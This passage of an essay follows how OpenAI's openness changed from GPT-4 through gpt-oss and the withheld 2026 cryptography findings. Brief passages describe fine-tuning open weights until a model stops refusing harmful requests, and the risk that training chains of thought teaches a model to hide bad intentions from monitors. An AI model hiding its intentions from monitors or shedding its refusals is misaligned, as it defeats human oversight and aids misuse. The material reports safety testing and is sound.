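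Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how machines might learn to generalize as well as people do. Sutskever said he had many opinions on this, but that it was one of the ideas researchers no longer discussed freely. He also said he now thought it more important to show the public powerful AI gradually. The two positions are compatible, since people can see what a system does without learning how to build it.

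### The critics

Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic AI, wrote on the day of the release that "we can call it shut on 'Open' AI". He complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about what was in GPT-4's training set. He slightly exaggerated, since OpenAI had named a few categories of data, but these were too broad to address his concern about using the model safely. He told Vincent that people need to know what assumptions a system has learned to judge where it will fail, and that he would not trust a self-driving car that had never been trained in snow.

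William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, accepted that a business was entitled to keep secrets, but he thought OpenAI was setting a "bad precedent". He asked how outside researchers could suggest a fix when the model went wrong without knowing how it worked.

Sutskever's offer of access to selected institutions addresses part of this. Researchers can find many of a model's failures by asking it questions, without its weights or a list of its training data. Without these, though, they are much less able to trace a failure to its cause, which is what Falcon wanted. OpenAI also decides who gets access. It has since given some outsiders more access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, including the evaluation group METR, had begun to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

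Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was more sympathetic. She thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy but worried about the centralization of power. "It shouldn't be up to individual companies" to make such decisions, she told Vincent. She wanted agreed rules and independent bodies to examine a model's risks and whether to release it. Of the three critics, she came closest to addressing the problem that Sutskever left open at Stanford, because an outside body could see a company's secrets without publishing them.

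Some observers suspected a legal motive. OpenAI had trained earlier GPT models on text from the web, much of it probably under copyright. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing companies that made image generators. When Vincent raised this, Sutskever said that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in its training data.

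His silence proves little, since a company that might be sued has reason to stay quiet whether or not it has done anything wrong. Fear of liability could explain why OpenAI kept the dataset secret, but not why it also withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute. Competition easily explains why it withheld those, so fear of liability was at most a motive in addition to the one Sutskever gave.

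### Measuring disclosure

Researchers at Stanford and other universities created the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much AI companies reveal. It gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it publishes about its leading model. When the first edition came out in October 2023, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, said the industry was becoming less transparent and gave OpenAI as an example, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

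| Edition | OpenAI model | OpenAI's score | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | GPT-4 | 48 | 37 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 | 49 | 58 |
| December 2025 | o3 | 35 | 41 |

OpenAI scored well above average on the Index in 2023 with GPT-4, the model whose methods it had withheld. The Index also gives points for usage policies, known risks and much else, so a company can keep its methods secret and still do fairly well. In 2024 OpenAI's score did not drop, but it fell below the average because other companies disclosed more.

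The drop to 35 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed their method between editions. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, in which companies could disclose information for the first time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that they also rewrote the criteria for 2025. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the others were made stricter, so a company could have lost points without changing anything.

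OpenAI's rank is a better guide, since every company in an edition faces the same criteria. Among the six companies in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Effort also affects the results, because companies that wrote their own reports tended to score higher. That should have given OpenAI, which submitted a report in 2025, an advantage over its rival Anthropic, which did not. Anthropic still earned all but two of the points that OpenAI did.

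In the 2025 scores for o3, a model released that April, OpenAI earned no points for disclosing the properties of the training data, the compute or basic information about the model. Its only point for how it acquired data was for naming its web crawler and explaining how a website could block it. It earned 60% of the available points on risks and 80% on measures to reduce them. It was one of four companies out of thirteen that tested for risks before release and published the results at release, but it did not publish the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those tests.

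This division resembles the one OpenAI forecast in the Charter, with less about how to build a system and more about its safety. The resemblance doesn't establish why OpenAI disclosed less, but individual items offer some evidence. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI: GPT-4* (2024) gave OpenAI a point for revealing that Microsoft owned GPT-4's hardware, and another for describing protections for the workers who labeled its data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* on o3 lists both the provider of computing power and the pay, location and protection of such workers as "Not disclosed". The later question about workers covered more than the earlier one, but OpenAI answered no part of it. Safety concerns probably don't explain why OpenAI withheld data workers' wages, since it is hard to see how anyone could use that information to build a dangerous model.

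## Rival explanations of the retreat, tested on the record since 2023

People explain OpenAI's retreat in four main ways. Musk accuses it of breaking a promise. Critics such as the journalist Karen Hao think it kept secrets to protect its business. OpenAI's defenders can reply that it announced its growing caution in advance, in the Charter. Others, including Sutskever, think the original openness was a mistake. These explanations can overlap. For example, proving that OpenAI broke a promise would not show whether it did so for good or bad reasons.

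### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for its intended purpose, and that the defendants had breached it by building a business and enriching themselves. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), he wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the company's conversion to a for-profit undone, and as much as $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm.

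Openness was a minor part of the case. In closing arguments on May 14, 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said that Altman and Brockman had grown rich while failing to open-source OpenAI's technology or prioritize safety, as its founding charter required. He presumably meant the 2015 legal documents, because the 2018 Charter does not require OpenAI to open-source anything. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, answered that no evidence showed Musk had put restrictions on his donations.

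OpenAI had already answered Musk more directly on openness soon after he sued, when it published the 2016 email in which Sutskever planned to share less, along with Musk's approving reply. OpenAI argued that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The exchange is strong evidence against any complaint by Musk that he was misled, because he had endorsed the plan. It doesn't answer the same complaint from the public, who had only the founders' announcement and interviews to go on.

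The court never decided whether Musk or OpenAI was right. On May 18, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the time limit as three years. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory jury's finding and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit on their verdict form and never reached the allegations (The Decoder, 2026).

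Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Whether he sued in time is a question of fact, which appeals courts are reluctant to reopen, and she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

Musk is not the only one to make this accusation. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?*, a review of Hao's book, also describes OpenAI as having "reneged on its founding commitments to share its research". The accusation is fair if judged against Altman's 2015 promise that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, but less clearly so against the written announcement, which only encouraged researchers to publish. OpenAI gave notice in the Charter that it would share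 less, but that did not release it from the earlier promise.

### The commercial explanation

In *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, Brodsky interviewed Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI and the industry around it. Brodsky described a gradual retreat from openness that began in early 2019. As companies competed harder for commercial advantage, they stopped sharing datasets, and OpenAI argued that disclosing too much would help its competitors. Hao added that the datasets have grown too large for anyone to check by hand, so "even OpenAI does not always know what is in their training sets". This could explain why a company doesn't list every document it used, but not why OpenAI named only broad categories for GPT-4 after giving each source's share of the training data for GPT-3.

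OpenAI acknowledged its commercial motive in 2023, when Sutskever ranked competition above safety as a reason for publishing less. The charge that it passed off commercial secrecy as safety better fits the 2018 Charter, where OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons.

On October 1, 2022, about five months before the release of GPT-4, Altman sent OpenAI's board an email that later came out at the trial (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI or another company released one. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

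In the email, Altman proposed being more open, partly to make it harder for new competitors to raise money. Someone worried about the spread of dangerous models might also want fewer groups to release them, so the email doesn't rule out a safety motive. But Altman did not mention danger in the passage Willison quoted. The email suggests that competition could influence OpenAI toward releasing a model as well as toward keeping one private.

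OpenAI's answer to the commercial charge is that its mission is to spread the benefits of AI and that its products do so. In its 2024 reply to Musk, it pointed to the free version of ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used, and to Digital Green, an organization that had used OpenAI's technology to make farming advice in Kenya and India a hundred times cheaper. Such benefits are a good reply to anyone who thinks only investors gain from OpenAI's work, but they don't address Hao's objection. She places herself in "the accountability camp" and wants companies to explain what data they use, how they test their models and what mistakes they find, which access to the products doesn't tell people.

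### Was openness the mistake?

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that publishing was right at the time but would become less so. Others go further and think openness was a mistake. Alexander objected to sharing everything from the start, and Sutskever came to call OpenAI's approach wrong in 2023. The best evidence for their view is how easily methods spread, as when Meta built its own model of GPT-3's size. But no catastrophe followed from that, and the critics feared the release of much more powerful systems.

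The usual reply is that secrecy concentrates power. Whittlestone made this argument in 2023, and Hao's demand for accountability rests on the same concern. That concern was also one of the reasons OpenAI was founded. Altman testified at the trial that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". In his April 2026 principles, he warned that a "small handful of companies" might come to control superintelligence, and said it would be much better if that power were decentralized among people.

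Altman's remedy is to give as many people as possible access to capable AI and to have democratic processes, rather than AI laboratories alone, settle the key decisions. Wide access is compatible with complete secrecy about how the systems work, but democratic decision-making is harder to reconcile with it, because citizens and legislators cannot decide much about systems that only the developers understand. They would need an independent account of the risks, though not the weights or every training technique.

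### "The wrong side of history"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled much more expensive American ones, and made its weights free to download. On January 31, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a user asked Altman whether he would consider publishing OpenAI's research, according to the AFP report in Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). Willison recorded the question as being about releasing model weights. Altman said that OpenAI was discussing it, and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed "a different open source strategy". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority.

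Less than two years earlier, Sutskever had predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing powerful AI was unwise. The head of OpenAI, which Sutskever had co-founded, was now leaning the other way.

Altman explained his thinking at more length that March, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, pointed out that OpenAI had complained to the US government about companies building on DeepSeek's freely available models, and asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to make its own freely available. "Yeah, I think we should do that," Altman said. He thought it fair to say that OpenAI had been "too conservative in the past", though he still thought there could be big risks in the future. He also thought AI would spread everywhere whatever OpenAI did.

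In the same interview he gave a reason why releasing a model might do OpenAI little commercial harm. Asked whether a website with a billion daily users or the best model would be worth more in five years, he chose the website. He expected all but the most advanced models to become commodities, products that customers can get from many suppliers at similar prices. A company that believes this has less to lose by giving away a model that is good but not its best.

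Altman also thought that DeepSeek's R1 had become so popular more because it showed users its chain of thought, the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers, than because of its ability. OpenAI had hidden these steps from users, and Altman maintained that it had "good reasons" for doing so but did not say what they were.

At the end of March, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open model within months. Fortune (2025) called it "a pretty big about-face".

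### What OpenAI released as gpt-oss

OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, though it had released other kinds of open model in between, such as the speech recognizer Whisper. The Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use, modify and sell the models. OpenAI said in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, one of its commercial models, on the main reasoning tests, and that the smaller could run on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory.

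OpenAI described the design of its two gpt-oss models in far more detail than it had GPT-4's. It published each model's number of layers, total parameters (117 billion and 21 billion) and number of parameters used at each step. It was much vaguer about training. It described the data as "mostly English" text with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge, and outlined the later training in a few sentences. The datasets and training code remained proprietary, according to *OpenAI's Strategic Shift*, a United Nations University analysis.

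In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI had done roughly the opposite, explaining how it built GPT-2 and GPT-3 while withholding the weights, permanently in GPT-3's case. A spammer or a terrorist wants a working model and has little use for a paper on how to train one, whereas a competitor with its own computers wants the training methods. OpenAI's choices therefore look more like a defense against misuse in 2019 and more like a defense against competitors in 2025. The inference is not conclusive, because better methods could also help someone build a dangerous model later, and because OpenAI had tested whether it could safely release the 2025 weights.

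Those tests were more thorough than anything OpenAI did before it withheld GPT-2. Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, or train it further, so that it stops refusing harmful requests. OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss-120b on specialized biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, until they no longer refused. When it tested these versions, none reached the level it classifies as "high" capability in its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous abilities. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the procedure, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

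OpenAI said the results "informed" its decision to release the models. This gave it a defined level of danger against which to judge a release, which it had lacked in 2019. It still had to guess at future risk, because attackers can use better fine-tuning methods as they appear.

OpenAI cited research, innovation and transparency as reasons for releasing the models. It also wanted to help small organizations and poorer countries that could not afford commercial models, and to spread "democratic AI" through capable open models made in the United States. It did not mention DeepSeek or the wish to forestall competitors that Altman had expressed in a 2022 email. The public reasons may be sincere, but that email and the timing of the release make it likely that competition mattered too.

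Sutskever predicted that people would come to see open-sourcing AI as unwise, but so far they have not agreed. More than three and a half years later, the practice remains in dispute, and his former company has partly returned to it. His argument, however, concerned only very powerful AI, and two of OpenAI's choices fit it. The company released gpt-oss only after judging that it fell below a threshold of danger, and it kept its strongest models on its own servers.

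### Whether OpenAI shared more safety research

In the Charter, OpenAI also expected that sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" would become more important. It has published a good deal of such work. It issues system cards with its major models, which report the risks it tested for and the measures it took. When it released gpt-oss, it published a paper on the fine-tuning tests and offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who found new safety problems. It also avoided directly training the models' chains of thought to look acceptable, since that might teach a model to hide bad intentions. It hoped other researchers would use the chains of thought to develop ways of monitoring models.

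OpenAI later started a blog for its alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The opening post, *Hello World*, compared the blog to a lab notebook and said it would carry "work that otherwise wouldn't have been published". It described the blog as a place for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper". The blog is evidence that OpenAI now shares more of this research. It is also an admission that some of the research would have gone unpublished for reasons other than danger.

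Research that might embarrass the company is a harder test. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025. He wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the economic research team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relied on reporting by *Wired*. Landymore, drawing on the same reporting, wrote in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that at least two members of the team had quit over OpenAI's reluctance to publish findings that AI could harm the economy. Brundage, the former policy researcher, complained after leaving in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

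Soon after Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but also "build solutions". He argued that OpenAI was "not just a research institution" but the leading company putting AI into the world, so people expected it to take responsibility for the results. That is a reason to do more than publish, but not to publish less, because a company that causes a problem is often the one best placed to measure it.

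Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, and neither article identifies a finished paper that OpenAI suppressed. The dispute still matters for the commercial explanation. OpenAI had expected sharing policy research to become more important, and that category includes work on the economic effects of AI. A finding about lost jobs also would not help anyone build a weapon. If managers held such findings back, safety and security were probably not the reason.

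OpenAI has since published at least one unwelcome result. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest research had found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee. The finding was awkward for OpenAI, which sells AI to businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Fortune* thought the result was buried in the report, and noted that OpenAI had paid the two academics among the report's five authors. In June, OpenAI (2026) had also begun a program to support outside research on AI's economic effects. OpenAI selects the researchers itself, as it did for the GPT-2 studies, so the program will be most convincing if they publish results that OpenAI dislikes.

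### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In 2026, OpenAI neither renewed nor withdrew its forecast that it would publish less. The Charter, which contains the forecast, was still on OpenAI's website in June, but Altman's April principles did not mention publishing. He did write that OpenAI might sometimes have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", and that it expected periods when it would need to work with governments and other AGI developers on serious safety problems before going further.

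Such a case arose within months. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. They do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

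The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They urged everyone to move to the newer standards and brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027.

This case matches the Charter's forecast more closely than any other. OpenAI gave a specific security reason for withholding the research, which was that an attacker who learned how to exploit the weaknesses could use them against systems that still depend on the old cryptography. Its warning about GPT-2 had been much more speculative. Outsiders also don't have to rely on OpenAI's word alone, because the government had referred to the discoveries in its own announcement on December 2.

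Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for the decision not to publish. OpenAI acted together with Anthropic, a direct competitor, and both gave up the prestige of publishing a major mathematical result. They may also have wanted to keep details of their unreleased models private, and announcing the discovery advertised what those models could do. But the danger of publishing would be reason enough even for a laboratory with nothing to sell. Anthropic made the same decision without being bound by OpenAI's Charter, so the concern that OpenAI had forecast was real, but this does not show that the Charter guided OpenAI's decision.

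The companies also did not treat all research on cryptography as too dangerous to share. Anthropic had recently published papers on lattice cryptography, a different branch of the subject, and the statement linked to them. The companies also quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy can only delay them. When GPT-2 was withheld in 2019, it was unclear what the public should do with the delay. This time the people at risk can use it to replace the vulnerable cryptography, and they can tell when they have finished.

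In 2019 Howard had defended the custom of warning first and publishing the details later. The companies gave a warning but set no date for publishing the methods, not even one after the vulnerable systems are gone. They consulted a government, so they did not decide entirely alone, but the statement mentions only the American government, and people in every country use the internet.
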